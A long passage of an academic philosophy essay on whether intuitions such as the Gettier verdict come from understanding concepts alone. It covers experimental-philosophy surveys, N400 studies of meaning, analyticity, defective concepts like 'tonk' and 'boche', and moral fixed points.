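Reading a questionnaire presumably does not change a person's grasp of a concept, so if her verdict depends on the order of the questions, something besides her understanding has probably affected it. In 2008, Stacey Swain, Joshua Alexander and Jonathan Weinberg tested for such an order effect with the story of Charles, whose brain a falling rock has rewired so that his estimates of the temperature are always correct, though he has no idea that this has happened. Students were more willing to say that Charles knows the temperature if they had just read about someone who clearly lacked knowledge, and less willing if they had just read about someone who clearly had it. Hawke and Schoonen report that for Gettier cases, effects of order and wording are only small to moderate. A defender can therefore say that verdicts about Gettier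 cases depend mostly on understanding and that other influences change them only slightly, but such verdicts would still not come from understanding alone.

Such influences seem to affect philosophers' moral judgments too. In 2012, Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman gave moral stories, like the one about pushing a man off a bridge, to professional philosophers, other academics and people outside universities. The order of the stories affected all three groups to a similar degree, and it also affected which general moral principles the philosophers went on to endorse. In 2015 they found that philosophers did no better when asked to reflect before answering, or when they specialized in the subject. These experiments don't show that philosophers' judgments about knowledge are equally unsteady, but they make it hard to assume without evidence that training protects philosophers' judgments.

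Training can also produce agreement without improving anyone's grasp of the concept. Weinberg and colleagues suspected that philosophy teachers either train students to have the standard intuitions or weed out those who don't. Fedyk (2009), in *Philosophical Intuitions*, defends experts differently. He distinguishes a person's own concept of knowledge from the prevailing one and from the correct one. An intuition may show how a person's concept represents knowledge, or it may show whether someone in a story really has knowledge. He thinks an intuition of the second kind need not be widely shared. We trust a physicist's judgments about gravity more than most people's because her concept is more accurate, and it is more accurate because physicists have investigated gravity. This defence of experts is reasonable, but it abandons the claim that understanding alone makes their verdicts good.

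### Who counts as competent

Suppose that most people in some group say that Bob knows. One defence is that they use the same word for a different concept. Both verdicts could then come from understanding alone, as the American and the English person can both be right about biscuits. Weinberg and colleagues had one piece of evidence on whether the concepts differ. They asked students about Dave, who gets a "special feeling" that a coin will land heads, is right about half the time, and is right this time. Only 2 of 61 Western students and none of 8 East Asian students said that Dave knew. The two groups seem to agree that a lucky hunch isn't knowledge, although eight answers are too few to show much.

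If people who disagree with Gettier have a different concept, as this defence claims, then he refuted a theory only about the concept that he and his readers happen to have, although he wanted to tell us about knowledge. The defence also needs support from something other than the disputed verdict, or it is open to Williamson's charge of dogmatism. A philosopher might look for that support by studying how people use "know" when they question a witness or decide whose directions to follow, but then she would be gathering evidence.

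Kirk Ludwig and Antti Kauppinen instead object to the surveys. They argue that a questionnaire collects first reactions, and that an answer shows a person's competence only if nothing else has influenced it. A student may misread the story, answer carelessly, or respond to what the question seems to suggest rather than what it says. In *The Rise and Fall of Experimental Philosophy* (2007), Kauppinen says that claims about our concepts concern what competent speakers would say in good conditions when only the meaning of the words influences them. He thinks we find this out by talking with people and asking for their reasons, as Socrates did. Ludwig thinks that people need practice to answer questions about imagined cases well, and that philosophers have had it.

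Someone can have everything she needs to answer correctly and still fail to. Ichikawa (2015), in *Intuitive Evidence and Experimental Philosophy*, gives the example of Bullwinkle, who is watching a chess game. He knows the rules and can see where every piece is, but he hasn't noticed that White can checkmate on this move. He has conclusive evidence that she can, but needs better reasoning to appreciate it. Surveying people like Bullwinkle would not help us find out whether White can checkmate. Ichikawa still thinks surveys can matter to philosophy in a limited way.

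If the reply is right, more careful thinkers should agree more with philosophers. Machery and colleagues tested this in their 2017 study by measuring how disposed people were to reflect, using a test on which the tempting answers are wrong. Performance on the test predicted the standard verdict, according to a message by the philosopher Nick Byrd collected by Altmetric, a service that tracks online discussion of research. This is some support for Ludwig and Kauppinen. But people who do well on such tests may differ from others in schooling and many other ways, so the result does not show that reflection removed mistakes.

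Weinberg and colleagues had replied to this objection in 2001, pointing out that many of the students had written comments explaining their answers and so had reflected a little. They also suggested that long discussion might make people agree on whatever verdict the order of the examples happened to favour. Nobody has shown that it would, but the suggestion raises a difficulty for Kauppinen's method. Philosophers who talk with a student until she agrees may be teaching her their theory rather than removing her mistakes.

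Ludwig's definition of an intuition does not remove the difficulty, since nobody can tell that a student's answer comes solely from competence without knowing what caused it. The definition also implies that an intuition can't be false, which Ichikawa thinks departs from how philosophers normally speak. Peter Singer, for example, says that many people have a mistaken intuition that they have special duties to their relatives, and he doesn't seem to be contradicting himself.

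Sosa replies that people who give different answers may be imagining different cases, since no story describes everything and readers fill in the rest. One reader may assume that Jill always buys American cars and that Bob is aware of this. Bob then has a good reason for his belief that does not depend on the Buick, and it is much more plausible that he knows. Another reader may assume that Bob has never thought about what Jill would buy next. Each could be right about the case she has in mind, and their concepts need not differ.

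This reply requires the fewest concessions, since it preserves both the shared concept and the competence of the people who took the survey. Researchers can also test it by adding details to a story or asking people what they assumed. But it applies to philosophers too. If readers supply different details without noticing, two philosophers who agree that Smith doesn't know may be agreeing about different cases. What a reader takes for granted also depends on her experience of cars and of people who buy them. Sosa can say that this experience only determines which case she considers, and that her understanding then supplies the verdict. The distinction is fair, but we can't tell from a person's answer which part came from experience and which from understanding.

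### Yellow trains, white trains and sour trains

Another approach is to ask whether the mind separates what words mean from what we believe about the things they stand for. If it does, researchers might be able to tell which of the two produces a given judgment. In 2004 the neuroscientist Peter Hagoort and colleagues in the Netherlands published an experiment that tested for this separation. Thirty people read sentences one word at a time while scalp electrodes recorded their brains' electrical activity. Each sentence came in three versions. For example, one read "The Dutch trains are yellow and very crowded", and the other two replaced "yellow" with "white" or "sour". The "white" version makes sense but is false, as Dutch people know, because their trains are yellow. The "sour" version doesn't seem to make sense, since sourness is a property of things we can taste.

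The researchers looked at the N400, a brain wave that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a person sees a word and is larger when the word fits badly with what came before. *Category Mistakes Electrified* describes the classic demonstration by Marta Kutas and Steven Hillyard, in which "He spread the warm bread with socks" produced a larger N400 than the same sentence ending in "butter". A larger font or a grammatical mistake does not usually have this effect. If the brain worked out what a sentence means before comparing it with the facts, "sour" should cause difficulty earlier than "white".

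Both words produced a larger N400 than "yellow", and the effect began and peaked at the same time for both. In a separate brain-scanning experiment, both increased activity in the same region at the front left of the brain. Hagoort and colleagues concluded that readers use their knowledge of words and of the world together. *Investigating the Comprehension of Negated Sentences Employing World Knowledge* mentions two later replications.

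This is strong evidence against the idea that readers finish working out what a sentence means before they consider whether it is true. It is much weaker evidence that the two kinds of knowledge do not differ, since the brain could use two different kinds at the same time. The researchers also found differences in the brain's responses. The N400 was slightly larger for "sour". "White" produced a burst of fast electrical rhythms that "sour" did not, while "sour" strengthened a slower rhythm more than the other words did. The researchers suggested that the brain keeps a record of what made a sentence hard to interpret.

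It is also unclear what the N400 measures. According to *Regression analyses of event-related brain potentials dissociate general reading experience*, researchers disagree about whether it reflects fitting a word into its context, retrieving its meaning from memory, or correcting a wrong prediction. It does not track truth. *Investigating the Comprehension of Negated Sentences* describes an experiment by Ira Fischler and colleagues in which the true sentence "A bee is not a truck" produced a larger N400 than the false "A bee is not an insect". The wave also varies with how common a word is and who is speaking, and it doesn't always appear when researchers expect it. *Comparing Brain Responses to Moral and Semantic Violations* describes a recent experiment in which sentences with a word that made no sense did not produce a larger N400 than ordinary ones.

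Even a perfect measure would not fully settle the question, because philosophers of analyticity mostly argue about a different kind of sentence from "Dutch trains are sour". The denial of an analytic truth, such as "Some bachelor is married", is easy to understand, and we reject it because of what we understand. A better experiment would compare such a denial with a sentence that people reject just as firmly on factual grounds, such as "There have never been any dogs".

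### Why some sentences seem analytic

Quine's followers can accept that "bachelors are unmarried" *seems* different from "there have been black dogs" and try to explain why. Quine suggested that a sentence seems analytic when it is central to our beliefs, so that giving it up would force us to change many others. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Georges Rey points out that the central sentences are often not the ones that seem analytic. The belief that the Earth has existed for more than five minutes is about as central as a belief can be, but nobody thinks it is true by definition. "A fortnight is two weeks" does seem true by definition, yet hardly anything else we believe depends on it.

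Hilary Putnam proposed that sentences that seem analytic contain words for which there is only one test. On his view, the only test for whether a man is a bachelor is whether he is married, whereas there are many tests for whether something is gold, and we could give up any of them. Jerry Fodor replied that there are always other tests, such as asking a man's friends whether he is a bachelor or noticing that he lives alone. But these tests work only because they are connected with whether he is married, while the test of whether he is married doesn't depend on them. So Fodor suggested that a sentence seems analytic when it states the test on which all the others depend. He thought this explains why the sentence seems analytic without making it analytic.

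If Fodor is right, someone may feel that a sentence is true in virtue of its concepts when the feeling only reflects how she applies a word. Rey objects that this explanation also covers sentences that aren't analytic. At one time doctors could probably recognize polio only by a set of symptoms that included paralysis, and every other test depended on that one. Yet "all cases of polio involve paralysis" was never analytic, and researchers later identified the disease by the virus that causes it. Rey adds that nobody thinks a doctor who proposes a better test for polio is changing what "polio" means, whereas a feminist who proposed calling unmarried women bachelors would obviously be changing what "bachelor" means. An explanation of why sentences seem analytic should account for this difference, and Fodor's doesn't.

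But the feeling that a word's meaning has changed can't be decisive either. Rey describes a Canadian case about whether the law could limit marriage to a man and a woman. Each side obtained a statement from a philosopher, and the two disagreed about whether the word "marriage" itself meant a union of a man and a woman. Some people who felt that two men marrying made no sense were probably reporting a firmly held belief. They could not have discovered this from the strength of the feeling.

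### Rey's comparison with grammar

Rey thinks philosophers should treat these feelings as linguists treat judgments about grammar. English speakers reject "Who did John and kiss Mary?" at once, though few can say what is wrong with it. Chomsky attributes such judgments to a largely innate system in the brain that contains rules the speaker has never stated. The judgments are evidence about the system, but other things also affect them. For example, people readily accept the headline "President shot!" although it breaks the rules for a complete sentence.

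Chomsky has sometimes extended this approach to meaning. He points out that "John killed Bill, so Bill is dead" differs from "John killed Bill, so John is dead", and the language itself seems responsible for the difference. Rey explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analyticity and Chomskyan Linguistics* how a sentence might then be analytic because of information stored with its words in the language system. On this approach, an intuition counts as a competence intuition because of its cause, which the person who has it may be unable to discover by thinking. Rey (2014), in *Analytic, A Priori, False-And Maybe Non-Conceptual*, separates the reasons people give each other in argument from the scientific explanation of how they know things. He thinks the scientific explanation may include a priori knowledge that would be useless in argument, because nobody can yet show which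 beliefs are examples of it.

This answers a Quinean who says there could be no difference between meaning and belief, but Rey doesn't claim to have shown that there is one. He points out an important difference between "Some bachelor is married" and an ungrammatical sentence. We can put "Some bachelor is married" inside a longer sentence and the result is grammatical, as in "Sue denied that some bachelor is married". If we do the same with an ungrammatical sentence, the result is still ungrammatical, as in "Sue wondered who did John and kiss Mary". So the language system doesn't seem to rule out "Some bachelor is married". Perhaps we reject it only because it is silly and false, as Quine thought.

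The language system does respond to some features of meaning, and these can affect grammar. "Sue doesn't like pistachios at all" is fine, but "Sue likes pistachios at all" is not, because "at all" needs something like a negation. The second sentence is still bad when embedded in "It is widely believed that Sue likes pistachios at all."

### What would settle the matter

Chomsky disagreed with Gilbert Harman by holding that "if I persuade you to go, then you intend to go" is a truth of meaning. He argued that when judgments differ like this, each side should develop a theory and test it. Someone who thinks the link belongs to the meaning of "persuade" should show that this assumption also explains other facts, such as how children learn the word and how other languages express the idea. Someone who thinks it is only a firm belief needs a general theory of how people form beliefs, one that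 predicts which beliefs will feel like truths of meaning. Chomsky thought his side was doing better, but he also suspected that much of what we call meaning can't be separated from belief.

For "bachelor", the strongest evidence would be an effect on grammar like the one with "at all", in English or any other language. Failing that, researchers could test whether children learn that bachelors are unmarried differently from how they learn equally familiar facts about bachelors, or whether the brain responds differently to "married bachelor" than to factual mistakes that readers find just as surprising. If careful searches kept finding none of these, and a general theory of belief explained why some beliefs feel like definitions, Quine's side would have won.

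English speakers can say "Sue knows whether it is raining" but not "Sue believes whether it is raining". Some linguists connect this with the fact that a person can know only what is true. If they are right, the intuition that nobody knows a falsehood plausibly comes from understanding the word "know". Gettier's verdict is that someone who is right by luck does not know. To show that this also comes from understanding the word, we would need similar evidence that the language system itself distinguishes such a person from someone who knows.

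## Whether a concept can commit its users to something false

Even if linguists showed that people reach the verdict on Smith just by understanding the word "know", the verdict could still be false. If understanding a word involves following rules for its use, someone who follows bad rules perfectly may accept a falsehood that seems obvious to her.

### Tonk

In *The Runabout Inference Ticket* (1960), the logician Arthur Prior invented a word to test the theory that rules of inference give words such as "and" their meaning, and that inferences by those rules are therefore valid. His word, "tonk", has two rules:

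- from A, infer "A tonk B"
- from "A tonk B", infer B

The first copies a rule for "or" and the second a rule for "and". Together, they allow this argument:

1. Snow is white.
2. So snow is white tonk squares have five sides.
3. So squares have five sides.

The rule for introducing "tonk" takes us from line 1 to line 2, and the rule for removing it takes us to line 3. Any sentence could replace "squares have five sides", so a person who accepts one truth and follows both rules can prove anything. If having a concept always entitled people to make its basic inferences, anyone who had the concept *tonk* would be entitled to believe everything.

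One reply is that there is no such concept. In the Boghossian and Williamson symposium, Boghossian argues that nobody could follow the rules for "tonk", because someone prepared to infer anything from everything would no longer be making inferences or forming beliefs. Prior's argument also assumes that we can put the two steps together. As Romero Rodríguez explains, this requires logical consequence to be transitive, so that whatever follows from a claim's consequences also follows from the claim. *The Meaning of Tonk* considers a logic without transitivity, where adding "tonk" is harmless. But we could hardly reason if we could not build on our conclusions. In *Knot and Tonk*, Button (2015) accepts that logicians can study languages that contain "tonk" but says we must refuse to add it to the languages we use.

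### "Boche" and "true"

On Michael Dummett's account, a person has the concept expressed by the slur "boche" if she is willing to infer "he is boche" from "he is German", and "he is cruel" from "he is boche". Boghossian finds it hard to believe that people who actually used such words failed to express complete thoughts, so he accepts that "boche" expresses a concept, but a defective one.

The word "true" may be a more serious case, since it is hard to do without. We seem entitled to infer "'Snow is white' is true" from "Snow is white", and the other way round, and likewise for any other sentence. Let L be the sentence "L is not true". Suppose that L is true. Then we can infer L itself, which means that L is not true. The supposition leads to a contradiction, so L is not true. But "L is not true" is the sentence L, so we can infer that L is true.

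Most philosophers look for a mistake in this reasoning. Matti Eklund instead thinks that the principles behind it may all be part of understanding "true", although they cannot all be correct. He distinguishes principles that are true by virtue of meaning from principles that fully competent speakers are disposed by their competence to accept. If he is right, an intuition that comes from competence can be false, and the argument that such intuitions need no evidence fails at its first step, which draws a conclusion about what justifies a belief from where an intuition comes from. His view also explains why each principle still seems true to a speaker who has decided to reject it.

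*Inconsistency theories* argues that if such words are meaningful, this view is incompatible with truth-conditional semantics, on which a sentence's meaning consists in the conditions under which it is true. JC Beall and Graham Priest object that Eklund has no account of what makes a principle part of a word's meaning, and he answers them in *Reply to Beall and Priest*. The objection matters because a rival could say that the principles are only firm beliefs about truth. The paradox would then be a problem with our beliefs, and the concept might be sound.

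### Proving nothing new

Nuel Belnap replied to Prior in *Tonk, Plonk and Plink* (1962) that the rules for a new word must be conservative, meaning that they must not let us prove anything in the old vocabulary that we could not prove before. "Tonk" fails because it lets us infer "squares have five sides" from "snow is white", and neither sentence contains "tonk". "And" passes. So does "square", because we can replace the word with its definition in any proof to get a proof without it. Adding "square" therefore can't lead anyone into a falsehood that they could not have reached already.

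But whether a word lets its users draw new conclusions depends on what they already accept. Someone who already believes that all Germans are cruel learns nothing new by applying the rules for "boche". Robert Brandom argues that we should therefore ask whether we ought to accept an inference, not whether we already do.

Belnap's requirement also excludes some useful words. Hale and Wright (2000), in *Implicit Definition and the A Priori*, point out that a scientific theory would hold little interest for us if it did not help us predict new observations, which we can describe without its special vocabulary. They also give an example of a word that meets the requirement although its rules do not fit together. To assert that "% numbers are F", a person must show that an arbitrary number is F, just as she must for "all numbers are F". But from "% numbers are F" she may infer only that *even*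 numbers are F. She can't conclude that 7 is F even though she had to show that it is, so it is hard to see what "%" could mean. Hale and Wright therefore also require harmony, a match between what we need to assert a statement and what we can infer from it. A rule that allows too few inferences is less worrying here, though, because it can't lead anyone to a falsehood.

### Putting the theory after an "if"

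Christopher Peacocke proposed that the rules for a genuine concept must never lead from truths to a falsehood. Boghossian objects that this is not enough, and gives the example of "flurg". Its rules let us infer that something is flurg if it is an elliptic curve with rational coefficients, a kind of equation, and that it corresponds to a modular form, a kind of function, if it is flurg. These rules never lead from truths to a falsehood, because every such curve does correspond to a modular form. Andrew Wiles had to prove a large part of this to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, and introducing the word "flurg" could not have replaced his proof.

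Boghossian thinks that the trouble with "flurg" and "boche" is that a person can't have the concept without holding a theory she could reasonably doubt. The remedy is to put the theory after an "if", as Frank Ramsey and Carnap did with scientific terms. Pauli's proposal about missing energy provides an example. Let T(x) mean that x is a kind of particle that carries off the energy that seems to go missing in radioactive decay. Pauli's theory is then T(neutrino), and we can split it into two parts:

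- Factual part: there is some kind of particle x such that T(x).
- Defining part: if there is some kind of particle x such that T(x), then T(neutrino).

The two parts together imply T(neutrino) by modus ponens, and T(neutrino) implies each of them, so splitting the theory loses nothing. Niels Bohr suspected that energy wasn't conserved in these decays. He could accept the defining part, deny the factual part, and so disagree with Pauli while using "neutrino" in the same sense. Physicists needed an experiment to show that there were neutrinos, and they detected them in 1956. No experiment could have refuted the defining part, because if no such particle existed, the "if" clause of that part would have been false and the whole sentence would still have been true.

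We can treat "boche" in the same way. If there is a property that every German has and that only cruel people have, then every German is boche and everyone who is boche is cruel. A single German who isn't cruel is enough to rule out such a property. The definition still holds, but we can't use it to conclude anything about Germans.

Boghossian claims that a concept is defective whenever a more cautious version of it is available. Taken literally, this seems to make "square" defective, since we could say "if there is a property that just these figures have, they are square". But anyone who can think of four-sided figures with equal sides and equal angles already accepts that some figures could have those features, so the "if" adds no useful caution. It would be better to call a concept defective only if it rules out a question that someone could reasonably ask, which is also Boghossian's reason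 for the rule.

Boghossian exempts basic logical concepts such as *if*, because we need them to state any cautious version of a concept. Williamson objected that we could be cautious without logical words, by following the rule "from T(A), for any word A, infer T(boche)". Boghossian replies that someone who follows this rule already has a concept that fits the theory and is only renaming it. A person who uses "boche" because she believes that *something* fits the theory needs the concepts *if* and *something*. This seems right, but it shows only that she is not to blame for reasoning with *if*. Boghossian deliberately leaves open whether an inference must also be valid to justify its conclusion. If we can't manage without the ordinary concept of truth, we may be equally blameless for using it, although its rules lead to a contradiction.

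### Arrogant definitions

Hale and Wright ask when we can stipulate that a sentence is true. Suppose a Victorian detective stipulates that Jack the Ripper is the person who committed a certain series of murders. He is assuming that one person committed them all, which he can find out only by investigating. They call a stipulation arrogant if nobody could justifiably affirm it without further investigation. The detective should have stipulated only that if one person committed all these murders, it was Jack the Ripper.

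They think that a definition of number can avoid arrogance and still lead to substantial knowledge. Their example is Hume's Principle, which states that the number of Fs is the same as the number of Gs if and only if we can pair the Fs one to one with the Gs. Nothing is different from itself, so we can trivially pair the things that are different from themselves with the same things. By Hume's Principle, the number of those things is identical with itself, so there is such a number, which we call zero. Exactly one thing is identical with zero, which gives us the number one. Exactly two things are identical with either zero or one, which gives us the number two, and so on without end.

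Hartry Field objected that Hume's Principle can't establish that numbers exist, so it should begin with "if numbers exist". Hale and Wright answer that the principle was supposed to explain what a number is, so without it we would not understand the "if" clause. They add that it is already conditional in form, since it specifies only what it takes for two numbers to be the same. In *Focus Restored*, Hale and Wright (2009) maintain that stipulating the usual axioms of arithmetic could not give us the same knowledge. Still, Hume's Principle implies that there are infinitely many things, which is a strong consequence for a definition.

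The form of Hume's Principle doesn't guarantee that it is true. Frege's axiom about extensions has the same form and leads to a contradiction, and logicians have found other principles of this form that are each consistent but can't all be true together. So even someone who accepts Hale and Wright's account needs a further reason to think that Hume's Principle is acceptable.

### Understanding a slur without drawing the inference

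Williamson denies that "boche" has the rules Dummett described. Most people who know what the word means don't think that Germans are cruel, and would never use it. If understanding the word is enough for having the concept, people can have the concept without being willing to make the inferences. *Inference, Reference and the Semantics of Pejoratives* (Williamson 2003) distinguishes a word's contribution to truth from its tone. On this view, "Goethe was a boche" is true, because Goethe was German, but a person who says it also conveys contempt. Similarly, "poor but honest" suggests a contrast that "poor and honest" does not, although both phrases apply to the same people.

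Ramírez (2012), in *‘Boghossian’s Blind Reasoning’, Conditionalization, and Thick Concepts*, quotes another example from Williamson. Someone who grew up among xenophobes might know no word for Germans except "boche". He could understand the word as they do without having the concept *German*, so he could not know the rule that leads from *German* to *boche*. Ramírez replies that this speaker must still learn whom the word applies to, and can separate this from the insult even without a neutral word. This seems right, but it supports Williamson as much as Dummett, because Williamson also separates them. Recanati instead denies that understanding a word is enough for having the corresponding concept. On that view, a person who rejects the slur could know what other people mean by it without having their concept.

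If Williamson is right, "boche" is not a defective concept. The belief that Germans are cruel is an ordinary false belief, and understanding the word doesn't incline anyone to hold it. "True" is a better example of a possibly defective concept, because people with no theory or prejudice to defend find its rules compelling.

### Whether a thinker has to check

Brandom says critical thinkers must examine whether they can defend the inferences that go with the words they use. Boghossian replies that this does not explain what is wrong with "tonk" and "boche". If having a concept gave people a right to its inferences until they found a problem, those who had not examined "boche" would have a right to think that Germans are cruel, and they plainly don't. So the concept has to be sound, whether or not anyone has examined it.

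Even if a concept's basic principles must be sound, it does not follow that a thinker has to know that they are. Hale and Wright think that people can know the basic principles of a subject just by taking part in a practice that accepts them, as long as those principles meet the conditions for a good definition. The assumption that the principles are sound would then be like one of Wright's props, which must be true but need no support until someone doubts them. In 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to Frege about the contradiction that Frege's Basic Law V implies. Before the letter, Frege was not to blame for relying on the axiom, but on this view he had no right to it. The letter gave him a reason to check whether it was sound.

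How we check a concept depends on which concept it is. For "tonk", the argument about squares is enough. For "and", a truth table shows that its rules never lead from truths to a falsehood. Checking "boche" is an empirical matter, because we have to look at Germans to find out whether they are cruel. George Boolos proved that Hume's Principle is consistent if a standard system of arithmetic is, but Gödel had shown that no such system can prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent. Our confidence in arithmetic therefore rests partly on ordinary evidence, namely that mathematicians have used it for a very long time without finding a contradiction. Someone needs this evidence to claim that the concept of number is sound, but not to use numbers.

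### Improving concepts

Eklund argues in *Intuitions, Conceptual Engineering, and Conceptual Fixed Points* that competence intuitions are reliable because having them helps determine which concept a person has. If a community agreed with us about everything except that it also called a different but similar-looking liquid "water", we would conclude that it used the word for a slightly different concept, not that it was wrong about water. This argument assumes that a concept's basic principles can all be true. If Eklund is right that the basic principles for "true" cannot all be true, the argument does not apply to that concept, at least without some restriction. Even a concept whose basic principles are all true may not be the best one to use.

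The argument also shows only that our intuitions tell us about the concepts we happen to have. Eklund thinks it would be miraculous if our concept of knowledge were the most useful one for epistemology. Physicists studying motion had to go beyond the everyday concept of weight. An astronaut weighs about a sixth as much on the Moon as on Earth, but giving her the same acceleration takes just as much force, and physicists needed the concept of mass to explain why. Eklund proposes that philosophers should likewise look for the best concepts, an approach he calls conceptual engineering.

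Kauppinen objected that people want to know whether they are morally responsible in the ordinary sense of the word, and have no reason to care about a concept philosophers invented. He would revise an ordinary concept only if it were hopelessly confused or too imprecise. Eklund answers that our original question may have been a clumsy way of asking about something else, just as someone who asked about weight may really have wanted to know about mass. This is plausible when a better concept explains what we wanted to understand. Otherwise the philosopher has changed the subject, so she needs evidence that the new concept is more useful.

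A concept that leads to a contradiction meets even Kauppinen's condition. Scharp (2018) thinks that truth is an inconsistent concept and that we should replace it for certain purposes, such as explaining the meaning of sentences. But Eklund sees a difficulty in replacing truth altogether. Stephen Stich suggested that people might aim for beliefs with a property slightly different from truth, which a belief about water can have if it fits either of two similar liquids. Eklund asks why we should not say instead that these people aim at truth, as everyone else does, but have a broader concept of water. He admits this does not show that replacing truth is impossible. He raises similar doubts about replacing *existence* and the most general moral concepts.

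### Finding the fault

A contradiction shows that something is wrong, but not that the concept is at fault. For "true", researchers could ask how people who have learned no theory react to the sentence L. If most say at once that it makes no claim, competence with "true" may include a limit that philosophers have left out of the rules, and the concept may be sound. If they accept each step of the reasoning and are baffled by the result, Eklund's view gains support. Even then, Priest could say that the contradiction is true and the rules are correct, so the dispute also depends on whether any contradiction could be true.

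"Know" leads to a similar paradox, which David Kaplan and Richard Montague described in 1960. Let K be the sentence "Nobody knows that K is true". If somebody knew that K was true, it would be true, so nobody would know it. Therefore nobody knows that K is true. But we have just proved K, so we seem to know it. The argument relies on two principles. The first is that nobody knows a falsehood, which plausibly comes from understanding "know". The second is that we know what we have proved, and this may be the one to restrict.

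A fault that appears only in sentences like K need not affect the verdict on Smith, just as the paradox about L does not make us doubt that "snow is white" is true. To test the verdict on Smith, we would want to state the rules for "know" and ask whether they let us prove anything new or rule out a reasonable question. Prior stated the rules for "tonk", but nobody has managed to state the rules for "know" in full.

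## Whether intuitions about knowledge and morality qualify

We can't tell whether the verdict on Smith needs evidence until we know exactly what the verdict is. Smith is an invented character, and Gettier used him only to show that a person can have a justified true belief without knowing. According to Boghossian, a reader who accepts the verdict may be inferring, from Smith's being in the situation Gettier describes, that he has a justified true belief but doesn't know. Or she may be considering the conditional "if Smith is in that situation, he has a justified true belief but doesn't know" and finding that it strikes her as true. Either way, we still have to ask how strong the connection is between the situation and the lack of knowledge.

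### What the Gettier verdict says

Perhaps the verdict is that, necessarily, anyone in the situation Gettier describes has a justified true belief without knowledge. It would then hold in every possible situation, as "all squares have four sides" does, and it could be a conceptual truth.

But Williamson points out in *The Philosophy of Philosophy* that the verdict is false on this reading, because the story leaves so much open. Someone on the hiring committee could have told Smith that the successful candidate, whom she did not name, had ten coins in his pocket. Smith's conclusion about the coins would then be knowledge, and every detail Gettier gives would still be correct. Or Smith could have learned that the president often lies about appointments, in which case his belief would not be justified. We could add a sentence to exclude each of these possibilities, but it is hard to see how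 we could exclude every possibility of this kind.

Williamson therefore treats the verdict as a counterfactual, a claim about what would be the case if something else were. Gettier's argument then becomes:

1. Someone could be in the situation that Gettier describes.
2. If someone were in that situation, he would have a justified true belief without knowledge.
3. So someone could have a justified true belief without knowledge.

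"If you dropped that glass, it would break" can be true even though you might drop it on a mattress, because we consider what would happen if other things were as they normally are. Likewise, line 2 can be true even though a talkative committee member might have told Smith about the coins.

On this reading, line 2 is not a necessary truth, because it could be false in a country where committees always told candidates such things. A person can understand the concept of knowledge without knowing how hiring committees behave, so understanding alone could not justify line 2. This fits Williamson's view that we judge Smith's case with the same abilities we use to judge what would happen to the glass.

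Anna-Sara Malmgren (2011) argues in *Rationalism and the Content of Intuitive Judgements* that the truth of a counterfactual depends on too much about the actual world. If a real applicant were in exactly the situation Gettier describes, and a committee member had told him about the coins, then someone in that situation would know, and line 2 would be false. Williamson accepts this and says we would just have to tell the story more carefully. But it would be odd if a fact about one stranger could show that philosophers had misjudged Smith.

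Malmgren thinks the verdict is only that someone *could* be in the situation Gettier describes and have a justified true belief without knowledge. The talkative committee member no longer matters, because one suitable way of completing the story is enough. Philosophers usually hold that whatever is possible in this sense is necessarily possible. On that view, the verdict is necessarily true if it is true, and a person could perhaps know it just by understanding it.

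Malmgren's proposal seems too weak, however. Suppose that Sue looks at her kitchen clock, which shows noon, and it is noon. The clock could have stopped exactly twelve hours earlier, so someone in this situation could have a justified true belief without knowledge. Yet a student who concluded that Sue doesn't know the time would have misjudged the story, and the proposal makes it hard to say how.

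Jonathan Ichikawa and Benjamin Jarvis (2009) suggest in *Thought-Experiment Intuitions and Truth in Fiction* that we understand Gettier's story as we understand other fiction. Readers assume that Sherlock Holmes has two nostrils, even if no story says so. Readers of Gettier similarly assume that nobody has told Smith about the coins. On this account, the verdict is that, necessarily, if everything is as it is in the story, someone has a justified true belief without knowledge. Unusual ways of filling in the text's details don't refute this, because they change the story. The account also explains the student's mistake, since the clock is working in the story about Sue.

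What is true in a story depends partly on what its readers assume, and readers learn what to assume from experience. Someone who had only met hiring committees that reveal their decisions early might imagine that Smith has heard the decision and so has knowledge. Ichikawa and Jarvis can give Sosa's answer, that experience only settles which case a reader considers, but here too it is hard to tell from a verdict how much the reader's experience contributed to it.

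Gettier's general conclusion in line 3 is a better candidate for a conceptual truth, because a single possible case makes it true, even if Gettier told his own story badly. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau (2014), in *The moral fixed points*, count it as one. They mainly aim to show that some basic moral principles are conceptual truths too.

### The moral fixed points

Cuneo and Shafer-Landau defend moral nonnaturalism, the view that there are moral truths and that natural facts, such as those that scientists study, do not by themselves make them all true. Critics ask how anyone could know such truths. Part of their answer is that anyone who adequately understands certain moral principles is in a position to know them. They call these principles the moral fixed points, and their examples include the following:

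- Killing another person for recreation is wrong.
- Humiliating people just for pleasure is wrong.
- There is some moral reason to help people in distress when doing so is easy and costs very little.
- Other people's interests sometimes matter more, morally, than our own.

"Wrong" here means that there is a moral reason against the act, though other considerations could outweigh it. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau also limit the principles to beings like us in a world like ours. If people came back to life soon after being killed, killing them might not be wrong even in this sense.

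Cuneo and Shafer-Landau think of a concept as an abstract way of thinking about things, with an essence that determines what it applies to. They count a proposition as a conceptual truth if the essences of its concepts make it true. So if it is a conceptual truth that recreational killing is wrong, it is part of the essence of *wrong* that the concept applies to every such killing. This claim is stronger than the claim that the principle is epistemically analytic. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau hold that no fact about killings has to make the principle true, whereas Boghossian thinks that even "all squares have four sides" depends on facts about squares. But someone who agreed with Boghossian about this could still accept that understanding the principle is enough to know it.

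Cuneo and Shafer-Landau give no general test for conceptual truths, but they list four signs:

- The proposition is necessarily true if it is true at all.
- It helps to fix what a subject is about. Someone who discusses theology but denies that God is perfect is probably not using the theist's concept of God.
- Denying it tends to bewilder people who have the concepts. Sharon Street, who rejects moral realism, writes that it seems "almost crazy" to deny that it is wrong to slaughter a baby in front of its captive mother.
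- A person can know it a priori, simply by understanding its concepts and how they are related.

They think that the fixed points show all four signs, and that this is good evidence but not proof. However, the evidence that the fixed points are epistemically analytic has to come from the first three signs, because the last is nearly the same claim.

Kyriacou, in *From Moral Fixed Points to Epistemic Fixed Points*, finds the same signs in principles about knowledge, such as that knowledge requires truth, and he includes Gettier's conclusion among them. Gettier's conclusion shows these signs less clearly. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau admit that it was far from obvious before 1963, and Ayer's definition of knowledge, which conflicts with it, did not bewilder anyone. Ayer was also clearly talking about knowledge, so people can discuss knowledge without accepting Gettier's conclusion. Kyriacou reasonably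 allows that some fixed points are less evident than others, but this still leaves less evidence for Gettier's conclusion than for "knowledge requires truth".

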